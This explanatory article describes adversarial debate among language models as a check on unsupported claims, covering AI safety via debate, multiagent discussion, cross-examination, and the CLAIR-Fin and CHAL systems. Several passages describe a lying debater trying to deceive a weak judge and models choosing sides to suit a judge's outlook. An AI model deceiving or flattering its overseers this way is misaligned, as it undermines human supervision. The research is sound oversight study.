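# Adversarial Debate Among Language Models as a Test for Unsupported Claims

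## Debate between language models and the idea of an unsupported claim

Adversarial debate among language models is a method of checking text in which two or more models challenge one another's statements over successive turns. Researchers first proposed debate as a way to train and supervise AI systems. Its narrower purpose in checking text is to expose statements that lack adequate support, so that the model that made them withdraws or corrects them, or so that they are marked as disputed in the record. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write just as fluently without grounds for a statement as with them, and the citations they provide often do not support the text.

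In a hypothetical example, a user asks about solar power in a coastal town. One model writes that 34% of households there have rooftop panels, and cites the town's 2024 energy survey. A second model, which also has the survey, objects that the survey counts building permits and contains no figure for households. The first model checks again, finds no such figure and withdraws the sentence. The exchange shows that the survey doesn't support the 34% figure, not that the figure is wrong.

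### Claims and their support

Such a debate examines individual claims. A claim is a single statement that can be judged on its own, usually one of many split from a longer answer. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, limit the term to statements of verifiable fact, which excludes opinions and advice. They also point out that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, one for each state, but further splitting could also produce "California exists".

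Splitting a sentence into claims can also change its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supported government regulation. If a program reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim is readable, but a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes regulation in health care may mark it false, even though the original sentence was accurate. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore count missing context as a defect only when restoring it would change the verdict. The same problem arises in a debate, where an opponent can easily refute a badly extracted claim that nobody made.

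A claim is grounded in a given body of evidence if it follows from that evidence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definition. A statement *s*, understood as of a certain time, is attributable to a passage or set of passages *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". One example in the paper is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The supporting passage gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968) but not his age. The statement is still attributable because the reader can work out his age from the dates. Support in this sense allows short inferences, so a search for matching words can't determine whether a claim is supported.

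Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the truth of the statement and the quality of the source out of the test. Later benchmarks also leave out the truth of the statement. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), for instance, counts a response as accurate if the document supplied with the request supports all of it.

A claim is unsupported if the evidence offered for it does not establish it, whether or not the claim is true. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines an incorrect citation in nearly the same words and sorts such citations into nine types. Some are crude errors, such as a changed number or a reversed finding, while others take more reading to detect. In "over-generalization", a finding about Twitter is presented as a finding about all social media. In "partial evidence", the source supports half of the sentence and does not address the rest,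 and in "no evidence", it contains nothing that supports the specific claim.

People make these errors too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of the medical literature that found 25.4% of quotations were faulty, a little under half of them seriously. Language models do worse on some tasks. The biomedical benchmark *OpenBioRQ* (2026) includes an audit of 4,649 citations by three models, all pointing to papers or records that exist. The cited work fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A second grading model put that last share at 10.6%, so the exact figure depends on the grader. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a finding by Wu and colleagues (2025) that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lacked support in their cited sources even when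 the model could search the web. It also describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the model drew on the source.

### Unsupported and false

"Unsupported" and "false" mean different things, as two cases involving the solar panels show.

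Suppose first that 34% of households in the town do have panels, and that the grid operator's register confirms it. The first model's sentence was true, but its citation gave it no support. The second model was right to object, and the debate should end with a new citation, because removing the figure would leave the reader without a true statement.

Now suppose the survey does contain the figure 34%, but as a misprint for 24%. The model has reported its source faithfully, so the claim passes the "according to" test even though it is false. An opponent that only compares the claim with the survey will not find the error. Catching it requires evidence from another source.

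In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the second case, in which a false claim has a citation that supports it. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a correct claim and a plausible false variant, and gave both claims citations that matched them equally well. They then replaced a growing share of the correct claims with the false ones. A standard metric that checks claims against their citations gave the same score throughout, even when every claim was false. The score from a metric that searched for outside evidence fell roughly in step with the error rate. The experiment doesn't measure how often well-cited falsehoods occur in practice, and the constant score was expected because the citations matched by design. But it does show that even careful citation checking can't replace looking for evidence beyond the citations.

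*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about lengthy past conversations, gives some sense of how often an answer is supported but wrong. For one system, 82.3% of answers were fully grounded, meaning that the conversation supported every checkable claim in them, while 73.6% were both fully grounded and correct. Nearly 9% of answers were therefore fully grounded but wrong. Some of these may not involve a mistaken source, since an answer can also consist of well-supported statements that miss the question.

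Source quality also varies separately. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web. They judged that 30.6% distorted their source and that 27.1% pointed to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 rarely chose unsuitable sources (8.0%) but often misreported its sources (42.3%), whereas the Claude Haiku model misreported only 12.3% but drew 30.1% from unsuitable ones. A small model, GPT-4o mini, did all the grading. It agreed well with human annotators on samples, but the totals still depend on a single grader's judgment. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) similarly found that the assistant Qwen Chat seldom cited sources without credibility,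 but in the answers where it did, about 60% of the factual content rested on them.

In a debate, a challenge is a turn that gives a specific reason why a claim or its support fails. It may dispute that the evidence establishes the claim, or that the claim is true. The first kind of challenge needs only a careful reading of the cited source. The second needs information from outside that source, and a debater without access to it can do little except express doubt.

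### Debate before a judge

The method has two origins, which differ in what ends the debate. The older is *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written when all three were at OpenAI. A person can supervise an AI system's training by rating its answers, but only as long as the person can tell good answers from bad ones. The paper proposes using a second system to help. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on one claim about this game, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

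"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each agent looks for the one point that most weakens the other's answer instead of listing every consideration, and the exchange stops when one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

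Irving and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect that debate lets a weak judge decide hard questions. They modeled the human judge as a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. On its own, *H* can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent may give it a piece of evidence *x* to check, the condition for a "yes" becomes ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), and *H* can answer the questions in NP, where a "yes" is easy to check once somebody has supplied the proof. An opponent adds a second quantifier, giving ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which means that there is a statement *x* that no reply *y* can defeat. Every further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the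 class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows the mechanism. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob points to that half, and she has to split it again. For a range of about a million numbers, twenty steps lead to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge could not have done the full count itself, but it has caught the error with some addition and one easy check. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since it assumes that both sides play perfectly.

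Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in prose, so the experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random non-black pixels. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. The honest player declared the true digit, the liar declared a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then chose between the two digits. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar got credit if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short account for a general audience, describes a game in which the liar tries to pass a 5 off as a 6 by revealing the curve at the bottom. The honest player counters with pixels from the top right, where most sixes have none.

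When the judge saw four pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Making the liar commit in advance mattered a good deal, since the honest player won only 74.4% of six-pixel games when the lie could change during play. The result also depended partly on a constraint that prose arguments lack, which is that players could choose pixels misleadingly but could not invent them. In a debate over text, the nearest equivalent is a quotation that the judge can trust to be genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided such quotations in debates between models about a story hidden from the judge.

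The original proposal used debate for training. Irving and colleagues expected that once the agents had learned to answer honestly, people could ask them for an answer without running a debate. Testing claims by debate instead uses existing models without further training, and requires a debate on each text that somebody wants to rely on.

### Discussion among models, and cross-examination

The second origin has no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the same question to several copies of a ChatGPT model for a round-robin discussion. Each copy answered alone, then received the other copies' answers and an instruction to update its own. This step was repeated until the copies agreed, usually with three copies and two rounds. On simple arithmetic, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8%. A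 plain majority vote among the copies reached only 69.0%, so most of the gain on that task came from exchanging answers.

Du and colleagues came closest to studying unsupported claims when they had copies of a language model write and discuss short biographies of 524 computer scientists. Where the model was unsure of a fact, the copies tended to produce different versions, and in discussion they often dropped it or settled on one version. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. However, Du and colleagues compared each biography with a list of known facts, so they did not count invented details on subjects the list did not cover. They also reported that the copies sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

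A panel can be homogeneous, made up of copies of one model, or mixed, made up of different models, usually from different developers. Du and colleagues also tried a mixed panel, in a very small test of 20 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Google's Bard alone solved 11, while the two solved 17 in discussion.

In the same month, *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) borrowed a different procedure, cross-examination, from the courtroom. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. Another, the examiner, questions it, asks follow-up questions for up to five turns, and then rules the claim correct or incorrect. In the paper's example, the examinee has claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked directly who the god of marriage is, it answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the original claim. Across four sets of factual questions, the method caught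 more than 70% of the incorrect claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were incorrect. The examiner consulted no documents but looked for contradictions, on the theory that a model with no real grounds for a claim will have trouble staying consistent. The method would therefore miss a false claim if the examinee's other answers were consistent with it.

### Judge, critic, round and consultancy

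Later work has mixed these designs, and the word "debate" now covers all of them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates debate before a judge from round-robin discussion. This distinction matters because a result about one may not hold for the other.

A debater is any model that makes, attacks or defends claims in the exchange. The judge decides which side or claim prevails, and can be a person, another model, or a fixed rule such as a vote. In the classic arrangement, two debaters each defend their own answer. Elasky and colleagues instead have a proposer give an answer and a critic assess it. The critic is free to agree, which suits claim checking because most of what a model writes may be sound, and a critic told to object every time would have to invent faults.

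In a round, every participant speaks once. The debaters may speak in turn or simultaneously, in which case each sees only what came before the round. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous rounds because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed and the judge decides whether to believe it. Khan and colleagues credit the design to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The comparison is necessary because the arguments and information in a debate might help the judge even without an opponent. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent is probably the reason. In the common version, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, so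 a judge who believes everything scores 50%. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes consultancy too easy to beat, since the consultant has to argue for conclusions it would not have reached. In their "open" version, the model defends the answer it actually gave.

### The argument in four premises

The case for using debate to find unsupported claims has four premises. Most papers rely on all four, but few set them out together.

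1. Ability: when a claim lacks adequate support, an opponent can find the flaw and state it.
2. Independence: the opponent does not share the error that produced the claim.
3. Firmness: debaters give way to good challenges and hold out against bad ones.
4. Recognition: the judge can tell a sound challenge from an unsound one.

If all four conditions hold, a good objection will usually defeat an unsupported claim, while a supported claim will usually face only a poor objection and survive it. A claim survives if it still stands after a specific challenge and the reply to that challenge. Survival is therefore evidence that the claim has support.

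Earlier work discusses each premise. Irving and colleagues were concerned with ability, and wanted debaters of roughly equal strength because a much stronger one might lie in ways that its opponent could not refute. Independence matters in Du and colleagues' account of the biographies, where disagreement between copies exposed shaky facts. The copies would not have disagreed if they had all held the same false belief. Du and colleagues also saw the importance of firmness, since they found their models rather "agreeable" and got longer debates and better final answers from prompts that made each copy more stubborn. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early discussion of the proposal, raised the question of recognition, which is whether people could judge accurately between debaters who were better than they were at persuasion and deception.

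The designs depend on the premises to different degrees. Round-robin discussion has no judge to recognize a bad challenge, so such a challenge fails only if the debaters themselves are firm enough to resist it. In a debate with assigned sides, neither debater is supposed to concede, and nearly everything depends on the judge. The solar panel exchange needed no judge because the first model rightly gave way.

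Surviving a debate is evidence that a claim has adequate support, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the debate defeats unsupported claims than supported ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 claims have adequate support, and that a debate defeats 18 of the 30 unsupported claims and, by mistake, 3 of the 70 supported ones. Of the 79 surviving claims, 67 have support, or about 85%, compared with 70% at the start. The debate's catch rate, which is the share of unsupported claims it exposes, is 18 out of 30. If the debate instead defeats 10% of each kind, 63 of the 90 surviving claims have support. That is still 70%, so knowing that a claim survived does not help a reader judge whether it has support.

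## How a debate over claims is run, turn by turn

How well a debate separates supported claims from unsupported ones depends partly on its design, and there is no standard design. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that each debate involves about a dozen design decisions, many of which the studies left unstated. Of the designs, 81.5% used copies of a single model and 86.1% passed every message on word for word. Motger and colleagues concluded that researchers chose these defaults by convention and seldom compared them with alternatives.

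### The procedure

A debate over the claims in a text can follow nine steps.

1. Split the text into claims. Each claim keeps a link to its original sentence, so that anyone can check whether the splitting changed its meaning.
2. Gather evidence. For each claim, this means the cited passage and any other source that the debaters may use.
3. Take first positions independently. Each debater assesses the claim before reading what the others think of it, because agreement means less once they have read one another.
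4. Challenge. A debater that finds a fault gives a specific reason and points to the relevant passage. A debater that finds none says so.
5. Reply. The model defending the claim answers that reason.
6. Revise or concede. The defender may withdraw the claim, narrow it or supply a better citation. A revised claim is a new claim, and the others may challenge it again.
7. Stop, either after a set number of rounds or when no challenge remains open.
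8. Rule. A judge or a vote decides whether each claim stands, falls or remains disputed.
9. Record the result in a claim ledger, a structured list of each claim with its evidence, challenges, replies and final status.

In the solar panel example from the previous section, the first model withdrew its 34% figure at step 6. It could instead have narrowed the sentence to the number of building permits for panels, which the survey does contain. The second model would then have had to check the new sentence.

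Some systems build these steps into the turns. In *HEDGE* (2026), a debate system for three to six agents, each turn must be one of seven moves: propose, support, refute, question, revise, summarize or retrieve. A refutation opens a side discussion, which lasts until the agents agree on an interpretation or produce an explicit resolution. The side discussion counts as one of at most 15 rounds, and the system saves a summary of its outcome to memory before the main debate resumes. A version of this rule for checking claims would also need to let the agents record a disagreement as unresolved, because the evidence may not settle it.

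### What a debate costs

The basic cost of a debate is the number of times the system has to call a model. With *n* debaters, *r* rounds and *j* calls to a judge, that number is

*n* × *r* + *j*.

*When Order Matters* (2026) used three debaters and four rounds, which makes 12 turns, and settled the answer by majority vote. Adding a single judge call would bring the total to 13.

If a text contains 20 claims and each gets its own debate, the total rises to 260 calls. If one quick check per claim clears 12 of them and only the other eight are debated, the total is 20 + 8 × 13 = 124 calls, less than half as many, but any unsupported claim among the 12 won't be debated. Neither total includes splitting the text or searching for evidence.

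Counting calls understates how much models must read in a long debate, because each debater usually rereads everything said so far. In a four-round debate with 12 sequential turns of 200 words, the debaters write 2,400 words but read 13,200. Extending the debate to six rounds increases the writing by half, to 3,600 words, but more than doubles the reading, to 30,600. Every call also has to include the evidence, which adds to the reading.

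Two common methods limit how much each agent reads. *L-MAD* (2026), a system for legal questions, shows each agent only the two most recent turns. Other systems, including about one in ten designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues, replace the full exchange with a summary. Both methods save money, but they can remove the detail on which a challenge depends. For example, a summary that changed "building permits" to "solar panels" would hide the only fault in the 34% claim. Motger and colleagues also found that studies rarely report accuracy together with running time or tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), so it is hard to say which savings are worthwhile.

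### Sides and names

Assigning sides guarantees that one debater looks for a flaw in every claim, but it also means that debater must argue against sound claims. Cao and Zhao (2025) applied this approach to exam questions in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*. They gave one model the official answer to defend. They told the other model that this answer was wrong and asked it to propose and defend an alternative. A judge who did not know the official answer read the exchange.

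The result depended heavily on the debaters' skill. Mistral 7B, the weakest of eleven models, won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 even when it defended the correct answer. To rank models fairly, Cao and Zhao therefore had every pair debate twice, with the roles reversed the second time. Reversing roles is also useful for checking a claim, because if the same model wins from both sides, the judge has probably responded to the debater's skill and not to the claim.

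Another problem is that debaters allowed to choose their own sides may pick the one that suits the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side each of four models consistently took on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with that side, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, but they were more persuasive when they defended their original side. However, when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the original side as better.

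The questions had no agreed answers, so the study can't show which arrangement leads to more accurate verdicts. It does suggest that a debater who is allowed to choose its side shouldn't receive a description of the judge. Elasky and colleagues' proposer-and-critic arrangement is a compromise, since the proposer defends an answer it gave before the debate and the critic is allowed to agree.

In the usual round-robin discussion, the prompt tells each model which answer is its own and which came from a peer, and these labels also influence debaters. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how often a model switches to its peer's answer ("conformity") and how often it repeats its own ("obstinacy") after two copies of the model disagree. For one Qwen model on a set of exam questions, conformity exceeded obstinacy by 0.608. When they removed the labels and left the answers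 unchanged, the gap fell to 0.024.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how a debater updates. The debater starts with a weight *α* on each possible answer. On reading the previous round, it adds *w*(self) to the weight of its own answer and *w*(peer) to the weight of its peer's. It then picks an answer with probability proportional to the new weights. The gap between conformity and obstinacy is therefore

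[*α*(peer's answer) − *α*(own answer) + *w*(peer) − *w*(self)] / total weight.

The two *α* terms are the weights the debater already placed on the answers, and the two *w* terms are the weights it adds based only on who gave them. Suppose a debater starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If it adds 1 to its own and 3 to the peer's, it switches to the peer's answer with probability 5/9, despite having first favoured its own. Without labels, it has no basis for adding more to one answer than the other. If it adds 2 to each, the probability of switching is 4/9.

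Anonymity matters for the premise of firmness, because a concession prompted by a label showing who wrote what doesn't show that the challenge was good. But anonymity suits round-robin discussion better than a debate with an attacker and a defender, where the roles reveal who wrote what. It also conflicts with keeping a full record. A practical compromise is for the program that runs the debate to hide the names from the debaters but record them in the ledger.

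### Turn order and evidence

Of the designs Motger and colleagues surveyed, 42.4% had debaters speak in turn, 47.0% had them speak simultaneously, and 8.0% mixed the two.

When debaters speak in turn, the second can answer the first within the same round. The second speaker also gets one more chance to attack, and nobody can reply to its last argument. Carro and colleagues found that this favoured the second speaker. Simultaneous rounds, such as those in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), remove that advantage and save time, because the program can call the models in parallel.

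The drawback of simultaneous rounds is delay. A challenge made in round 1 is answered in round 2, and the challenger can respond to that answer only in round 3. A two-round simultaneous debate therefore doesn't show whether the challenger accepts the answer, which is often what a reader most wants to know about a disputed claim.

Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, tested turn order while holding the models and instructions constant. Three small models discussed 20 months of US inflation data, five times each, over two rounds. In one arrangement, each model saw what the others had already said in the current round. In another, it saw only the previous round. In a third, a judge model ranked the speakers after the first round, used the ranking to influence the speaking order, and silenced the lowest-ranked speaker in the second round.

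The models referred to one another slightly more when they could see the current round, but the difference from the second arrangement was not statistically significant. The third arrangement brought the models' forecasts closer together than the second did, by 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Zargari Marandi did not measure whether the forecasts were accurate, and removing a speaker may by itself reduce the spread of opinions. Such convergence could be harmful when checking claims, because the silenced model might be the only one with a valid objection.

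The evidence debaters use affects which errors they can find. If they all read the same documents, they can argue about what the documents support, and a judge can check every quotation, but any gap or misprint in those documents affects all of them. If each debater searches separately, one may find a source that contradicts another debater's. They may then argue about which source to trust, and the judge needs access to both. Only 6.0% of the designs in the survey let debaters consult external sources, so most published results provide little evidence about challenges that depend on new evidence. A reasonable arrangement is to start with shared documents and let any debater add a source, provided that everyone can read it before the next round.

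### When to stop, and how much to debate at once

A fixed number of rounds makes the number of model calls predictable and gives every claim the same scrutiny. *L-MAD* uses three rounds before a vote. *When Order Matters* uses four because, in a pilot, agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by the fourth. But a fixed number wastes calls on undisputed claims and may end a dispute that needs another turn.

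An adaptive debate ends once the judge can decide it. In the design by Cao and Zhao, the judge names a winner or asks for another round, with a minimum of two rounds and a maximum of five. Their 5,500 debates contain a little over 11,000 rounds, or about two each, so the judge usually decided at the first opportunity. If there is still no winner after five rounds, the defender wins. That rule is sensible when the defender holds the official answer, but in a debate over claims it would count a claim as having survived even though the judge could not decide about it. The record should mark such a claim as disputed.

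Other adaptive debates stop when the debaters agree. That saves the most calls on easy claims, but it ends the debate early when all the debaters share the same error.

The last choice is whether to debate a whole report or its individual claims. Debating a whole report takes far fewer model calls, and it can catch two claims that contradict each other or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the rest. However, the debaters choose what to attack, so a sentence they never mention may be sound or may have been overlooked. An unsupported figure can also go unnoticed in a mostly accurate report. Debating each claim separately gives every sentence its own result, but it takes many more calls and loses some context.

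### CLAIR-Fin, a system that debates only some claims

In *CLAIR-Fin*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks every claim but debates only those with weak evidence. It answers questions about long financial reports, where the same figure may appear in the text, a table and a chart. Its nine agents all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The first agent turns the question into one to eight claims and gives each a type. A claim can state a number, a trend, a cause, or a ratio derived from other figures. Three agents then search the report for evidence, one each for prose, tables and charts. A calculator works out quantities such as growth rates from the table cells.

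The system next gives each claim a coverage score, written *A*(*c*), by adding up a weight for each kind of evidence it has found. The weights depend on the type of claim:

| Type of claim | Table | Calculated figure | Prose | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Trend | 0.45 | – | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Cause | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Ratio | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | – |

If a claim's score *A*(*c*) is below 0.75, it goes to debate. Otherwise it goes straight to a final audit. A numerical claim with evidence from a table, the prose and a chart scores 0.55 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.70, so it goes to debate. One with a table cell and a calculated figure scores 0.85 and skips the debate. Ten table cells count the same as one, because the score depends only on which kinds of evidence are present.

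Faria and colleagues describe this as a rule that sends weak or conflicting evidence to debate, but the formula has no term for conflict. A trend claim with evidence from both a table and a chart scores 0.90 and skips the debate, even if the chart appears to show something different from the table. The final audit handles such conflicts by multiplying the weight of each kind of evidence by the system's confidence in the best item of that kind, then choosing the kind with the highest result. Tables and charts have equal weight for trend claims, so in this example the audit chooses the one with the higher confidence. Faria and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold by hand.

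For a claim that does go to debate, the procedure is as follows.

1. An agent called the Affirmative Counsel drafts a short case for the claim from the evidence.
2. A model checks this draft before the opponent sees it. The draft passes if the model finds that the evidence entails it, with a confidence of at least 0.5. If it fails, the system tries to repair it once. If it fails again, the system marks the claim as having insufficient evidence, and there is no debate.
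3. The Adversarial Counsel reads the draft and the same evidence. It lists any faults, using six categories of attack, and rates each as low, medium or high in severity. Its instructions allow an empty list.
4. If there is a fault of high severity, the Affirmative Counsel revises the draft and the Adversarial Counsel reviews it again. This can happen at most twice.
5. The final audit writes one sentence from the evidence, and a model checks whether the evidence entails that sentence. If not, the system reports that the evidence is insufficient.

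The check at step 2, which Faria and colleagues call chain-of-custody verification, stops the two counsels from arguing about material that isn't in the evidence. It uses the same model and instructions as the final check at step 5, so the two checks are not fully independent. An error in how the model judges entailment can get past both.

The description also allows a rough estimate of the number of model calls. A claim that skips the debate needs two calls for the audit. A debated claim needs five if the opponent finds nothing serious, and nine if there are two revisions, not counting a repair at step 2. About 65% of claims went to debate, so the average would be between about 4 and 6.5 calls per claim. Faria and colleagues did not measure the number of calls or the time.

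### Why some causal claims skip the debate

Causal claims are among the least likely to be challenged in CLAIR-Fin, though they often need it more than numerical claims do, because a source may report two events without showing that one caused the other.

Suppose the claim is that inflation fell because the central bank raised interest rates, and the system finds one relevant passage of prose. Prose has a weight of 0.75 for causal claims, so the coverage score is 0.75. The rule sends a claim to debate only if its score is *below* 0.75. This claim therefore skips the Adversarial Counsel and goes directly to the audit, though a threshold of 0.76 would have sent it to debate.

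Faria and colleagues point this out and say it is deliberate. They treat one well-grounded passage as enough because financial reports explain causes in prose. They also acknowledge that exaggerated causal claims, one of the six faults the Adversarial Counsel looks for, are the least likely to reach it. If the system can't split a question into claims at the first step, it restates the whole question as one causal claim, which is then also likely to skip the debate.

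The audit still provides some protection. If the passage says only that inflation fell *after* the bank raised rates, a strict check should reject a sentence that says inflation fell *because* the bank raised them. But if the report asserts the cause without good grounds, the sentence follows from the passage and passes, whereas an opponent could have asked what else changed that year.

### The ablation

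Faria and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank. They then ran an ablation, removing one component at a time. Their main measure, faithfulness, is how well the retrieved evidence supports the answer, which corresponds to groundedness rather than truth.

| Version | Faithfulness | Fully correct answers | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
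| Full system | 0.889 | 59.2% | 94.6% |
| Without evidence weights | 0.883 | 58.5% | 94.0% |
| Without the check before the opponent's review | 0.857 | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Without the final audit | 0.845 | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| Without debate | 0.770 | 52.4% | 89.6% |

Removing the debate hurt performance the most. Out of 500 questions, fully correct answers fell from 296 to 262, and questions the system declined to answer rose from 27 to 52. The version with debate answered more questions and got more of them right, so debate did more than make the system cautious.

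This result may not generalize, because all 500 questions concern one document from one institution. A model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the faithfulness of the answers. Two banking experts also gave the answers 4.34 and 4.21 out of 5 for faithfulness, but they rated only the full system, so their ratings don't show what the debate contributed. Faria and colleagues compared adaptive debate with no debate, but not with a version in which every disputed claim gets two rounds, so the result doesn't show that the adaptive rule is better than a fixed one.

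A basic system that retrieves passages once and then answers scored 0.780, slightly more than CLAIR-Fin without debate. HyDE, which drafts a hypothetical answer and uses it to search for evidence, scored 0.874 without debate, only 0.015 below the full CLAIR-Fin. Better searching may therefore provide most of the improvement that debate does here.

It's also unclear how the debate improves the answers. In the final audit, the model is instructed to write its sentence from the evidence alone, as if the debate had not happened, and it doesn't receive either counsel's arguments. According to the Adversarial Counsel's instructions, its findings feed into the verdict. But the published rules base the verdict only on the entailment check and the weight and confidence of the evidence, while the Adversarial Counsel's findings enter a separate risk score. From this description, it isn't obvious how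 a revision made during the debate could affect the published sentence. The large drop without debate is a real measurement, but explaining it would require tracing individual claims through the system.

### Claims that no document can settle

CLAIR-Fin can check a claim against a report because the report is supposed to contain the answer, but many claims have no such document to check against. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents CHAL, a protocol for questions on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position, such as whether free will exists. Because debaters have no text to check claims against, CHAL requires them to set out their reasoning in a form that others can attack.

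For every claim, the debater must list the assumptions, evidence or other claims it depends on. The debater must also give an inference chain of at least three steps: one or more premises, a single inference, and the conclusion. The inference is labeled as deductive, inductive or abductive (reasoning to the best explanation). Finally, the debater must make at least one falsifiable prediction, describe a test for it, and state which result would count against the claim.

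A hypothetical claim might be that a subsidy increased the number of solar panels in a town. One premise might be that installations doubled after the subsidy began, and another that they did not rise in neighbouring towns. The abductive inference is that the subsidy is the most likely cause. The prediction might be that installations will fall by at least a quarter within a year if the subsidy ends. An opponent can then accept both premises and still attack the inference, for example by arguing that electricity prices rose only in this town. In CLAIR-Fin, the same claim would have skipped the debate if a single sentence in the town's annual report had credited the subsidy.

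After a briefing, each debater writes its opening position in this form. In each round, the debaters first challenge specific parts of one another's positions. The defender must refute, concede or defer each challenge. An adjudicator, also a language model, then scores both sides between 0 and 1. If one side leads by at least a set margin, it wins the exchange. Otherwise, the exchange is unresolved. Finally, the debaters revise their positions. A defender that lost must weaken the challenged part and add the objection to its list of counterarguments. An unresolved exchange goes into the position as an open question.

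Each definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim in a position has a strength between 0 and 1, while counterarguments and open questions have none. No claim may be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. The strength of the position is the average strength of its claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of claims. Four claims with an average strength of 0.6 give 0.48, and a fifth claim with a strength of 0.6 raises this to 0.50. The formula therefore rewards a debater for adding claims, which would be a poor incentive in a system meant to remove unsupported ones. The requirements for each claim could be useful without this formula.

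Giovannelli and Kent tested how much the adjudicator's standards affect the outcome of a debate. Two debaters, one with an empiricist outlook and one with a supernaturalist outlook, argued about free will ten times under each of three standards, starting from the same positions each time. When the adjudicator scored only logic, the empiricist did better in eight of the ten debates. When it weighted logic and ethics equally, the empiricist did better in all ten. When it scored only duty-based ethics, the supernaturalist had the higher score in nine, including one apparent tie. The share of unresolved exchanges rose from 7.8% under logic alone to 73.2% under ethics alone, largely because most of the disagreements had no ethical content to score.

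These questions have no accepted answers, so the experiment can't show that debate led to better positions. It does show that a claim can survive under one standard and fail under another even when the arguments are much the same, so the ledger for such a debate needs to record the standard the adjudicator applied.

The protocol also takes a lot of time and computation. With *N* debaters, *R* rounds and up to *S* challenges to each opponent per round, a debate can have up to *R* × *S* × *N* × (*N* − 1) exchanges. In the free will debates, each of the two debaters made about 25 challenges over five rounds, or about 50 exchanges in total. Adding a third debater, with the same number of challenges to each opponent, would triple that to about 150. Under the logic-only standard, an average debate took 19 minutes, and the models read about 849,000 tokens and wrote about 259,000.

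## Kinds of error that challenges expose, and kinds they miss

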